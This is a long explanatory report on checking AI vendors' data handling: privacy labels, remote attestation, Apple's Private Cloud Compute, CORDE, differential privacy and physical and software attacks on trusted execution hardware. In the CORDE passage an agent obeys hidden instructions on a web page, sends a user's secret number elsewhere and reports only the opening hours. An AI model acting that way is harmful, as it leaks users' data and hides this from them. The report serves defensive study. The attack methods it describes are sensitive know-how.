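Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for new and updated apps since December 2020, and Google made its own version, the Data Safety section, mandatory in 2022. Developers declare which types of data the app collects and why. The stores display these declarations without checking each one against the app's behaviour.

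The most direct way to check a privacy label is to run the app and compare its traffic with what the label declares. Koch and colleagues did this in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022) for 1,687 iPhone apps from the German store. They put 18 known pieces of data on the test phones to look for in the traffic, then opened each app without interacting with it further. At least 276 apps, or 16 percent, transmitted data that their labels did not declare. The true rate is probably higher, since many apps collect most of their data only after someone signs in and uses them.

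*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) studied 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple introduced privacy labels. Among the apps that claimed to collect no data, about 80 percent contained a tracking library and 69 percent contacted a known tracking company when first opened. Their labels aren't necessarily false, because a library can be inactive and a connection doesn't always contain data that Apple requires developers to declare. *Lalaine* (2022) examined both the code and the data flows of 5,102 iPhone apps, so it could check the declared purposes as well as the types of data, which is harder to do from traffic alone.

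Other studies compare labels with privacy policies. This is much cheaper, so the samples are larger, and the mismatch rates are also much higher:

- *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) collected data on 2.4 million Google Play apps and 1.38 million App Store apps. Only 50.2 percent of the former and 69.2 percent of the latter had a label at all. At least 40 percent of the Google Play apps had inconsistencies between label and policy.
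- *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) cites an analysis of 354,725 iPhone apps. Fewer than a third had both a label and a policy, and 88 percent of those showed possible discrepancies. It also cites Mozilla's review of 40 leading Android apps, almost 80 percent of which had labels that didn't match their policies.
- *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) used language models to read the policies of 474,669 iPhone apps. Of the apps whose labels said they collected no data, 97 percent had a policy that suggested otherwise.

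Some of the labels counted in the 97 percent may be accurate but paired with a privacy policy that is too broad. Companies often use one policy for a website and several apps, or copy a template that permits more than they do. For desktop agents, the 16 percent from observed traffic is the better starting point, but it is a minimum, measured several years ago in apps running without user interaction.

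Carelessness probably explains many of the errors. In interviews summarised by *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), developers misunderstood the terms on Apple's form and were unsure what they had to disclose. Some declare too much, as one would expect if they were confused. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) followed Google's labels for a year and examined developers' difficulties with them. But developers also have a motive to declare too little. *Honesty is the Best Policy* cites evidence that apps lose demand when their labels disclose sensitive data. It also cites a 66-week study that found likely under-reporting by developers who had to add a label to release an update.

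*Disclosure Divergence* (July 2026) translates Google's labels and the corresponding policies into one set of terms, compares them on a large scale and ranks the mismatches by how sensitive the data is. This can identify apps that deserve a closer look. Because the method compares two declarations, it can't establish which one is wrong or detect an upload that both omit. The paper also cites a finding that the Apple and Google labels often disagree, which may reflect different definitions or different behaviour on the two systems.

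Privacy labels would be a poor fit for desktop agents even if developers filled them in perfectly. Vendors can distribute desktop programs from their own websites, where no store requires a label. Apple's categories also don't include the contents of other programs' windows, so an agent that uploaded one approved window and one that uploaded the whole screen could both truthfully declare "user content".

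## Remote attestation of the vendor's servers

Traffic capture can't show what a vendor's server does with a screenshot after receiving it. Remote attestation gives outsiders evidence about the software running there. The server's processor signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, and the client sends data only if that program is on a public list.

*Private Cloud Compute*, which describes Apple's own attested system, lists what can go wrong in an ordinary cloud service. TLS often ends at a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, and an engineer who turns on logging there to trace a fault may record thousands of requests in full. A software update can add a log entry that happens to contain personal data. Administrators who connect to a server during an outage can copy any data on it.

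### The protocol, step by step

The server runs its program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates and encrypts the program so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. In cloud services, the protected program is usually a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Some NVIDIA GPUs have a matching mode, so the virtual machine can check the GPU and then run the model on it.

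A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. As the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into one value, the measurement. A common method updates a running value *m* with each component *c*, so that the new value is H(*m* ‖ H(*c*)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing or reordering any component changes the result.
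2. The program creates an encryption key pair inside the TEE. The private key never leaves it.
3. The client sends a challenge, a random number it has not used before.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the challenge and the public key together, using a signing key that the hardware's maker has certified.
5. The client checks the signature, checks that the challenge is its own, and looks for the measurement in a transparency log of approved releases.
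6. If every check succeeds, the client encrypts its data to the public key. Only the program in the TEE can decrypt it.

Each signed item prevents a particular deception. Without the challenge, an operator could save a statement from an honest server and replay it after installing different software. Some systems instead use keys that expire, which limits replays to a short period. Without the public key, the operator could pass on an honest server's statement but substitute its own key and read everything the client sent. Without the log, the client would know the program's hash but not whether anyone outside the company had seen the program.

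The acceptance rule combines the three checks:

accept = Verify(*σ*, *m* ‖ *n* ‖ *k*) ∧ (*n* = *n*₀) ∧ (*m* ∈ *L*)

Here *σ* is the processor's signature, *m* the measurement, *n* the challenge in the signed statement, *n*₀ the challenge the client sent, *k* the public key and *L* the log; ∧ means "and". In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) combine the first two conditions and write the rule for a server program *B* as *A*(*B*) = VerifyAttestation(*m*(*B*)) ∧ *m*(*B*) ∈ *L*. Both versions of the rule depend on which program is running and contain no term for what it does with the data.

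### How a log proves that a release is on it

A phone or laptop can't download an entire log before every request. Log operators therefore arrange the entries in a Merkle tree, which lets them prove with a few hashes that a given entry is present.

In a log with eight releases, A to H, the operator hashes each release, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH, then pairs those to get ABCD and EFGH, and combines these two into a single hash called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends the client the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The client hashes C, combines it with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the result matches the root that the operator has signed, C is in the log. Faking the proof would require two different inputs with the same hash.

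The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, so the number of hashes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up. A million entries require 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash.

If clients refuse to send data to server programs that aren't in a public log, the vendor has to publish a program's measurement there before that program can receive any data, and can't remove it later without being noticed. The log can't stop the vendor from writing a program that copies users' data.

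This deterrent fails if the operator keeps two logs and shows one to researchers and the other to a particular user. Each log would pass the mathematical checks. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) calls this a split view and explains that someone other than the operator has to detect it, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare the roots they have received. An operator could also show an old version of the log that omits recent entries. Some newer systems run the log itself inside a TEE to prevent both.

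### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the model on the user's device. Apple set five requirements for the system. The table gives the main mechanism for meeting each one and the evidence available to outsiders.

| Apple's requirement | Main mechanism | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|---|
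| Stateless computation: the server uses data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards | The server deletes the request when it finishes, and changes its disk's encryption keys at every restart | The published server software |
| Enforceable guarantees: privacy doesn't depend on outside components such as load balancers | The user's device encrypts the request directly to approved servers | The software on the device |
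| No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no way around the protections | The servers have no remote login or debugging tools, and only predefined logs and metrics can leave | The published server software |
| Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one user's requests | A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and only a few servers can decrypt each request | The software on the device, and statistics on how Apple selects servers |
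| Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the software that is actually running | A public log of measurements, which devices check before sending data | The log and the software images |

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release, so researchers can hash it and compare the result with the log. It also offers a Virtual Research Environment, which runs a slightly modified copy of the server software on a Mac. Researchers can send requests to this copy and watch how it handles them, which they can't do on a live server. Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts.

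The images can appear up to 90 days after the log entry, so a device may send data to a release that no outsider has been able to inspect yet. If that release copied data, researchers could discover it only after the data had been taken.

In the original design, Apple makes the processors, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs the service. A user who distrusts Apple therefore has to rely on Apple's hardware to report accurately on Apple's software. Apple has an outside observer monitor part of the process for checking new servers, but the signed statements come only from Apple's hardware.

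### Moving to Google's data centres

That changed in June 2026, when Apple began running some PCC workloads on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new servers handle the most demanding tasks, including "agentic tool-use". They use TDX-enabled Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip, which checks that a machine has started correctly. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software, the layer beneath the protected virtual machine, so that outsiders can inspect it too.

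For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware and key at the start of a chain of signatures. An attacker who stole one vendor's signing key could fake that vendor's statement but would still need to defeat the other's. This is more secure than relying on a single vendor, provided the two don't share a weakness.

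Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, to reduce the risk of tampering in the supply chain. A valid signature shows that a processor is genuine, but not where it is or who has had access to it. Someone could buy a genuine server, tamper with it and use it to produce valid statements. The ledger makes it possible to check whether a machine belongs to the fleet.

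Husain and Nguyen point out that the new arrangement makes users depend on more companies, more firmware and more supply chains. Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Apple also said that the Google servers would get the full set of protections gradually over the summer preview, so early users had weaker protection than the finished design is meant to provide.

### What an independent analysis found

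*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) examines the client side of PCC on a Mac and an iPhone with some security features disabled. It traces requests between the system's background programs and confirms that the devices use the protocol Apple has published. One of these programs, `privatecloudcomputed`, validates the server's attestation and sends the request. The acceptance rule protects users only if the client applies it.

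They also built their own chat program on top of PCC. It never included earlier messages in a request, so a reply that referred to one would have suggested that the server had stored it. They found no such replies. This fits Apple's claim that it keeps nothing, but it's weak evidence, since a server could save every request and never use the copies in its answers.

Their other experiments concerned the tokens a device uses to prove that it may use PCC. A device first gets a long-lived token, then exchanges it for batches of "one-time" tokens, one of which accompanies each request. The results differed from Apple's documentation in several ways:

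- The same one-time token worked for between two and five requests.
- Tokens copied from another Mac worked, even in combinations that Apple says its servers reject.
- The server accepted a long-lived token with its signature overwritten by zeros, although Apple's published source code includes a check of that signature.
- One-time tokens contain an extra value that can link them to the long-lived token, and so link a user's requests to one another. Only the server processing the request receives everything needed to do this.

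None of these flaws lets an outsider read a request. The link between tokens weakens Apple's claim that requests are unlinkable, but only if the processing server misbehaves. The missing signature check is more relevant to attestation because someone who read the published source would have concluded that the server checks signatures, when in practice it didn't.

Reproducible builds might have helped explain that difference. PCC does not have them, so nobody outside Apple can match the published source code to the program recorded in the log. Researchers can analyse the program itself, but it lacks the function names that would make it readable. Dittmar and colleagues could therefore confirm that clients follow the protocol, but not that the servers run the published source code.

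They also found that the user isn't told when a request goes to PCC and can't restrict Apple Intelligence to local models. But their statement that enabling Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's email to PCC seems too strong. Their own table lists Mail's automatic previews as local, and only the separate summary and reply features as using PCC.

### Are desktop agents using it?

Google and Meta also have such systems in production, as the essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes. Meta's Private Processing runs WhatsApp AI features, such as message summaries, on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's own AI chips for some features of its phones. Like PCC, both are meant to keep the operator from reading users' requests, and outside firms have audited both. They differ from PCC mainly in how much of the software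 outsiders can inspect and whose hardware they must trust.

These systems serve writing tools, message summaries and phone assistants. As of early December 2026, no vendor of a major desktop agent has announced that it processes its ordinary users' screen data on attested servers. Apple comes closest, since PCC now handles requests from Macs that involve agents using tools, but this differs from running an agent that watches the screen and clicks.

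On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was piloting Private Inference, which keeps data isolated while a model works on it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that the product is in alpha and has no published price. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it is for business customers, runs in "attested confidential environments" and has no date for general release. Individual subscribers who use Computer History are therefore outside the pilot. Even for the businesses in it, the attestation's value will depend on whether OpenAI publishes measurements and software that others can inspect.

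Each of OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, works on its own computer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promises each dot "a protected workspace". This can keep one customer's agent away from another's data, but a customer needs a signed measurement to check what OpenAI itself can see.

According to 凤凰网, a scheme Anthropic announced in September stores business customers' data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, and sends them the results of automatic monitoring directly. Customers can control retention of the stored data, but the scheme doesn't let them verify what software handles the data while the model is processing it, which is what attestation addresses.

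### Two programs that pass the same checks

Even if a vendor processes screenshots on attested servers and every signature is valid, its program still has to read the screenshots, and nothing in the acceptance rule prevents it from keeping some of what it reads. Haldar, Chandra and Franz made this objection in 2004, writing that cryptography "is good at certifying entities" but unsuited to certifying behaviour.

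Husain and Nguyen demonstrated the problem in a November 2026 paper on Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw image to PCC, which checks it and turns it into a signed JPEG. They asked whether anything technically prevents the PCC program from learning from the image during this process.

Husain and Nguyen built a small version of the system on their own computers, with two server programs. Both resized a photo and returned it. The second also computed a gradient, the set of numbers that training would use to adjust a model, and saved part of it. They put both programs' measurements on the log and sent 27 photos to each program. Both programs passed every check, and the photos they returned matched each other byte for byte. As a control, Husain and Nguyen removed the second program from the log, and the client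 then rejected it.

The saved gradient took up about 48 KB per photo and was as good as a copy of what the model had seen. The reason is simple algebra. In the first layer of their network, each neuron multiplies the input *x* by weights *w* and adds a number *b*. If ℓ is the model's error, then

∂ℓ/∂*w* = (∂ℓ/∂*b*) · *x*

The gradient includes both derivatives, so dividing the first by the second recovers *x*, as long as the second isn't zero. Husain and Nguyen recovered every 64 × 64 pixel input with an error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel. This method works for a gradient computed from a single image in a network with this kind of first layer, but many real training set-ups are harder to reverse.

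Text in a screenshot would be unreadable in a 64-pixel thumbnail. At 512 × 512 pixels, where a user could make out large text and the general layout, the gradient took up about 3 MB and recovery was just as exact. A dishonest vendor would have little reason to store gradients when it could save a compressed screenshot. The result matters more for interpreting a vendor's promises, because a company could truthfully say that it deletes all screenshots while keeping data from which it could rebuild them.

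The extra work was hard to notice from outside. In the main test, the second server took up to 2.1 milliseconds longer to reply, and in some runs there was no difference. A client with very precise timing might detect the delay, but PCC's acceptance rule doesn't include timing.

The experiment is less damaging to Apple than it may sound. Husain and Nguyen say they have no evidence that Apple trains on these photos. They also approved both programs themselves, so the client was certain to accept both. On the real system, Apple would have to log the second program and publish its image, where researchers might find the extra code. The program would also have to get the gradient out of a server that lets only predefined logs and metrics leave and makes its disk unreadable at every restart. The model on Husain and Nguyen's computers had no such restrictions.

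The experiment shows that these protections come from the program's design and from people who inspect it. The attestation only lets a client confirm that the server is running the program those people inspected.

### What the inspectors have to read

A measurement is only as informative as the review of the software behind it. That review needs to cover more than the program file. Husain and Nguyen also list the model's weights, configuration files, use of outside tools, storage and outgoing connections.

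Configuration is the part most likely to change. For instance, a program can have a setting that turns on detailed logging. If the measurement covers the setting, switching it on produces a new measurement, which the client will look for in the log. If the program downloads the setting after it starts, the measurement stays the same and the client does not detect the change. Such a setting is the server's equivalent of the flag xAI used to turn off Grok Build's uploads. Apple prevents servers from loading new code after start-up and protects the model files in the same way as the code. Reviewers still have to determine which other inputs can change the program's behaviour.

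A reviewer can't inspect model weights the way they would ordinary code, by finding the line that writes to a disk, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers. If the program lets the model call tools, the model can send data out in response to particular inputs, and reading the code will not show which inputs trigger this.

Even with reproducible builds, a source-code review only shows how the program is supposed to behave, and reviewers miss things. A user who relies on attestation therefore also relies on somebody's judgement of a large body of software, and has to know who made that judgement and what they looked at.

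### Data that leaves the protected part

A TEE keeps outsiders from reading a program's memory, but it doesn't restrict what the program sends over the network or writes to disk. This is a serious gap for agents, because they search the web, open pages and call other companies' services, and each of those requests can contain something the user typed or had on screen.

Vendors also need some information for safety monitoring. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing reviews conversations automatically and is meant to pass only predefined, limited signals to the company, so that staff don't see the content. The exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires OpenAI to report. According to OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention*, it keeps these images for manual review even for customers whose data it otherwise doesn't retain. The Next Web's *OpenAI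 previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the scheme is for eligible business and API customers, not consumer ChatGPT plans. Shiina and colleagues add that even limited signals can reveal more as reviews accumulate.

CORDE, a proposed system published in November 2026, follows a rule called "confine or declare". Data derived from a user stays inside the TEE unless the program first writes the exact data, the recipient and the reason to a log that the user can read.

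CORDE enforces the order in software. A library labels each value that comes from a user and anything computed from it, and code can't send a labelled value out until the log confirms that it has stored the declaration. The log runs in its own TEE with its own key. Before sending any data, the user's client checks which log the server is tied to, so the operator can't write declarations to one log and show the user another. The log gives each user's declarations consecutive numbers and signs the latest number when the user requests the declarations, so a user who receives 39 records and a signed number of 40 can tell that one is missing.

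In a demonstration with invented data, a user gave an agent a secret reference number and told it not to share it. When the user later asked for a café's opening hours, the café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the number to another address, and the agent followed them. Its answer mentioned only the opening hours, but the declaration showed the outgoing request containing the number. The user learned of the leak afterwards, so CORDE would not have prevented it.

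Recording the requests raised the mean time per task by 0.44 percent, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, over 723 test tasks with an average of 18.5 outside requests each. The agent finished only 13 percent of the tasks, but it did equally badly without CORDE. Shiina and colleagues also recorded the requests at the receiving end, and all 13,402 of them matched a declaration.

CORDE relies on vendors being unwilling to leave evidence of misconduct. A vendor could declare data in an encrypted form that only it can read, or hide it inside harmless-looking text. That would leave a suspicious record, but somebody would have to look at it, and few users will read 18 entries for every task. CORDE's automatic code checker covers only the part that runs the agent, so reviewers still have to trust or inspect the software that runs the model.

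### Google's design for private statistics

Some of these gaps close if the vendor needs only statistics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses to learn how people use AI features without seeing individual conversations.

Each device encrypts its data and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs allowed to process the data and the settings that matter for privacy. A key service running in a TEE holds the decryption keys and releases them only to programs that match the policy. Before uploading, the device checks that both the key service and the policy are in a public transparency log. The policy fixes the privacy settings, so Google can't change them for data it has already received. Anyone can rebuild the key service and the processing programs from open source code and compare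 the results with the log.

Inside the TEEs, a language model may first summarise or classify each upload. The system then combines the uploads and adds random noise to the totals, using a method called differential privacy. For any two sets of uploads *D* and *D*′ that differ in a single upload, and any set *S* of possible results, the method *M* has to satisfy

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

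With small values of ε and δ, the published result is almost equally likely whether or not a given upload was included, so it reveals very little about that upload. The policy specifies ε and δ, and the key service counts how often Google has used each upload. The policy doesn't need to specify the language model's instructions, because the limit holds whatever the model produces from each upload.

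This is a guarantee about behaviour, which Husain and Nguyen found missing from PCC. It is possible because the design only permits noisy totals as output, and an agent that has to reply to a particular user's email can't work with those. A desktop agent's vendor could use the design for telemetry, such as which features people use or where tasks fail, but not for the screenshots its model works from.

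Cheu and colleagues list several limits to their system's guarantees. The sizes of encrypted files, the timing of programs and patterns of memory access may reveal something about the data. Outsiders can't verify that Google deletes uploads on schedule, because Google controls the clock the system relies on. An inaccurate clock would also disrupt Google's own processing, however. The privacy limit applies to each upload separately, so someone who sends a hundred uploads has weaker protection than someone who sends one. The guarantees also assume that the processor's maker is independent of the company running the service and doesn't collude with it.

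### The other upload channel

Attestation covers one connection to one server, but a client can have other connections. Grok Build, for example, uploaded repositories to a storage address separate from the one it used for its model. Even if xAI had run the model on an attested server, those uploads could have gone ahead and every attestation check would have passed.

An auditor has to list every address the client contacts and check whether the client requires attestation from each one before sending data. Telemetry, crash reports and stored files often go to ordinary servers, sometimes run by other companies. The auditor can test the requirement on a spare machine by redirecting the attested connection to a server that has no valid attestation. If the client still sends the data, it isn't enforcing the requirement.

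Attestation also makes traffic harder to inspect. A PCC client encrypts the request to the server's own key. This prevents Apple's load balancers from reading the request, but it also blocks the user's own proxy from reading it, as ZCode's extra encryption did. A tester therefore has to capture the data on the device before it is encrypted. Dittmar and colleagues had to disable some of the Mac's security features to do this.

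The same data can also reach the vendor by more than one route. If OpenAI attested only the server that writes Computer History's summaries, a user would still have to trust OpenAI's account of what happened to a summary sent back to the company in a later chat.

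## Attacks on the hardware behind attestation

Remote attestation depends on the server's processor to protect the data inside the TEE and the key that signs the attestation statements. Since 2025, researchers have extracted both from server processors, in some cases with brief physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment.

### Stolen data and forged statements

An attacker who can read the memory of a server's TEE sees whatever that server is processing. If a vendor spreads its users' requests evenly over 1,000 servers, an attacker who breaks into one sees about 0.1 percent of the requests, and has to break into more servers to see more.

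A stolen signing key is much more useful to an attacker. The attacker can sign a statement containing the measurement of an approved program, the client's challenge and the attacker's own public key. The statement passes the client's checks of the signature, the challenge and the log, so the client encrypts the screenshot to the attacker's key. The computer that receives the screenshot needs no TEE and can run any software. The attacker can use the same stolen key for any number of these imitation servers, in any location.

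A remote user can't tell an imitation server from a genuine one, because the signed statement is the only evidence the user has. However, Intel's and AMD's statements, or the certificates that come with them, identify the chip whose key signed them, so 1,000 imitation servers using one stolen key would all appear to be the same chip. Someone would have to collect statements from many users to notice this, because each client normally sees only the statements sent to it.

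An attacker can also forge a statement without stealing the key, by changing the stored measurement before the processor signs it. The false statement then carries a genuine signature. This works only on machines the attacker has tampered with.

### Three physical attacks in 2025

Researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail within about a month of each other in autumn 2025. All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The first two work on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5.

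| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel protections affected | SGX | SGX | SGX and TDX |
| AMD protections affected | None reported | SEV | SEV-SNP |
| NVIDIA protections affected | None reported | None reported | GPU attestation |
| Reported cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Physical access to the server | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Physical access, plus control of the operating system |
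| Main result | Extracts the attestation key | Reads protected memory | Extracts Intel attestation keys, and other keys from an AMD virtual machine |

SGX, Intel's older technology, protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the WireTap team extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes. The team then used forged statements to obtain the keys of two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret, which had relied on SGX to keep data from the people running their machines. By compromising one machine, the team could decrypt data from across each network.

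Researchers at KU Leuven built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham. KU Leuven says that the attack leaves no trace and that an attacker could get access through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance.

TEE.fail matters most for AI services because it works on the server processors they are likely to use. Those processors include Intel's 4th and 5th generation Xeon and its Xeon 6, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster* that they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They built their equipment from second-hand parts, whereas an earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

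Researchers bypassed NVIDIA's protection by attacking Intel's. With a forged Intel attestation, they could present an attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. They tested this on applications including a front end for a language model, which passed NVIDIA's check while running without any TEE protection. A desktop agent's vendor could in principle deceive its users in the same way.

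The AMD result was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation statements. Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them in encrypted form, whereas AMD does its signing on a separate security processor on the chip.

### The shared cause

All three attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. In simplified form, the processor computes

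*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*)

where *P* is the data, *a* its physical address, *K* a secret key, *E* the encryption function and *C* the ciphertext that goes to the memory module. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

An observer can therefore learn something about the data without breaking the encryption. If a program keeps storing "yes" or "no" at one address, the observer sees the same two ciphertexts recur. Once they know which is which, they can read every later answer. Old ciphertext also remains valid, so the processor will accept an outdated value as the current one.

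Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, avoided this by adding a value that changed with every write. That version protected at most 512 MB of memory, while the server version had to protect up to 1 TB, about 2,000 times as much. Storing and checking these values for that much memory would have slowed the processor, so Intel dropped the protection. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix this with an update to existing processors. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for new hardware is not a realistic answer for now.

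A fourth physical attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. It makes a memory module silently ignore a write, so the processor reads the old value as if it were the new one. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of parts at $159, excluding labour and research. The attacker must control the server's software and needs one brief visit to fit the device, then carries out the rest of the attack from software.

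On Intel TDX, the DDRop researchers read a protected virtual machine's memory and then restored its state, so that its attestation showed nothing unusual. They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and Intel's hardware signed the false attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers showed the memory reading only in TDX's default memory-protection mode. The forgery also works in the optional stricter mode, so turning that mode on does not restore trust in the attestations. DDRop also interferes with virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the team reports forged attestations only for Intel.

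### Attacks that need no interposer

Other attacks require only control of the server's software, especially the hypervisor, the program that creates and manages its virtual machines. TEEs are designed to protect data from this kind of attacker, so the chip makers acknowledge the flaws these attacks exploit and fix most of them.

Several attacks target a table that AMD's SEV-SNP uses to record which virtual machine owns each page of memory. A malicious host can interfere while the security processor fills in this table as the server starts. RMPocalypse, disclosed in October 2025, let a host corrupt the table and so alter a protected machine's memory. AMD has released a fix, according to *Security Center*, the server maker MiTAC Computing's list of security notices. Fabricked let a host read and change protected memory and forge attestation statements, and it succeeded every time (Tom's Hardware's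 *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*). AMD has since fixed that flaw too.

Mior, made public in November 2026, gives a host the same powers and works on servers with or without the Fabricked fix. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the research team's summary, calls it a software-only attack. The server must contain a device such as a graphics card, but servers that run AI models usually do. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that all 1,000 attempts to read and write a protected machine's memory succeeded. The team tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135, and had to modify the server's start-up software. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August but planned to send server makers the complete update only in December, so many servers are probably still vulnerable.

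The same article covers Skyfall, which leaks data that a virtual machine leaves behind in the processor's cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had altered to pause at the right moment. A real attacker would need another way to time the pause. AMD's fix for the processor is also dated 12 August, and server makers were due to get theirs in November.

Intel's TDX has had fewer published software attacks in this period, but one was serious. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) lists five vulnerabilities, the worst of which let a host completely take over a protected virtual machine while moving it between servers. Intel supplied fixes between September and December 2025, before the details were published in February 2026. In April 2026, another team showed with TDXRay that a host can infer sensitive data from the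 pattern of a program's memory use. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent this by following the company's guidance. The AI service's developers must therefore prevent the leak themselves, and users can't check through attestation whether they succeeded.

### When an update can't restore trust

After a flaw comes to light, a remote user needs to know whether the server has the fix. Attestation statements include firmware versions for this purpose. AMD also ties the signing key to the version, so that old firmware can't pass itself off as new. Each chip contains a secret root seed *r*. Simplified to a single version number *v* between 0 and 255, the seed for that version is

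*s*ᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*r*)

which means that the chip applies the hash function H to the root seed 255 − *v* times. Firmware version 10 gets the result of 245 hashes and version 9 the result of 246. Someone who steals the version 9 seed can hash it again to get version 8, but would have to reverse a hash to get version 10. When AMD fixes a flaw and raises the version number, a seed stolen through the old firmware becomes useless for imitating the new one.

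The scheme fails if someone gets the root seed, because every version's key is derived from it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the seed using only software on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge statements for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released. They reported the first part of the attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD has issued a security notice, but an update can't make a copied seed secret again. A cautious client would refuse all statements from Milan processors, which it can do because AMD certifies each chip's keys.

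### What the chip makers promise

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to fix TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a report of an attack that required access to the motherboard. Intel also said that TEE.fail did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

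Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." This is a fair objection to the way the industry describes the technology, as protection from the cloud provider itself, because a cloud provider has physical access to its own servers. It is wrong as a description of the makers' technical documents, which have long excluded active tampering with hardware.

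The company that owns a server usually also runs its hypervisor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that SEV-SNP is designed to guard against attacks from that company's software, but assumes the company won't tamper with the hardware. They take the physical attacks as confirmation that the makers were right to exclude such attacks from the threats SEV-SNP covers. That view is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers and other tenants.

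The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks is much less reasonable for a user who wants to check a desktop agent's vendor. If the vendor owns its servers, it has the physical access needed for the excluded attacks. If the vendor rents them, the hosting company has that access, and the user has to trust a business they may never have heard of. A vendor who rents can also buy one genuine server, extract its key in an office and use the key to sign for imitation servers elsewhere, which guards at the data centre can't prevent.

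Chip makers sometimes fix attacks that they treat as out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates in December 2025, as an extra precaution, for an attack that needs physical access. AMD's firmware also now checks for one kind of memory tampering when the server starts and reports the result in its attestation. Firmware could address these problems, but it can't fix the encryption weakness behind TEE.fail.

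### Revoking compromised machines

The simplest defence is to reject attestations from hardware with a known problem. After a security update, Intel runs a process called TCB recovery, described in its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*. A client can then tell from a server's attestation whether the operator has installed the update, and can refuse to send data if not. This works well for flaws like the TDX migration bug, but only if a fix exists and clients insist on it.

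Requiring machines to be up to date does little against TEE.fail, because the stolen key came from a machine that was already up to date. A chip maker can also revoke an individual chip's certificate, but only after learning that its key was stolen, and a thief who uses the key sparingly is unlikely to be noticed.

### Proving where a server is

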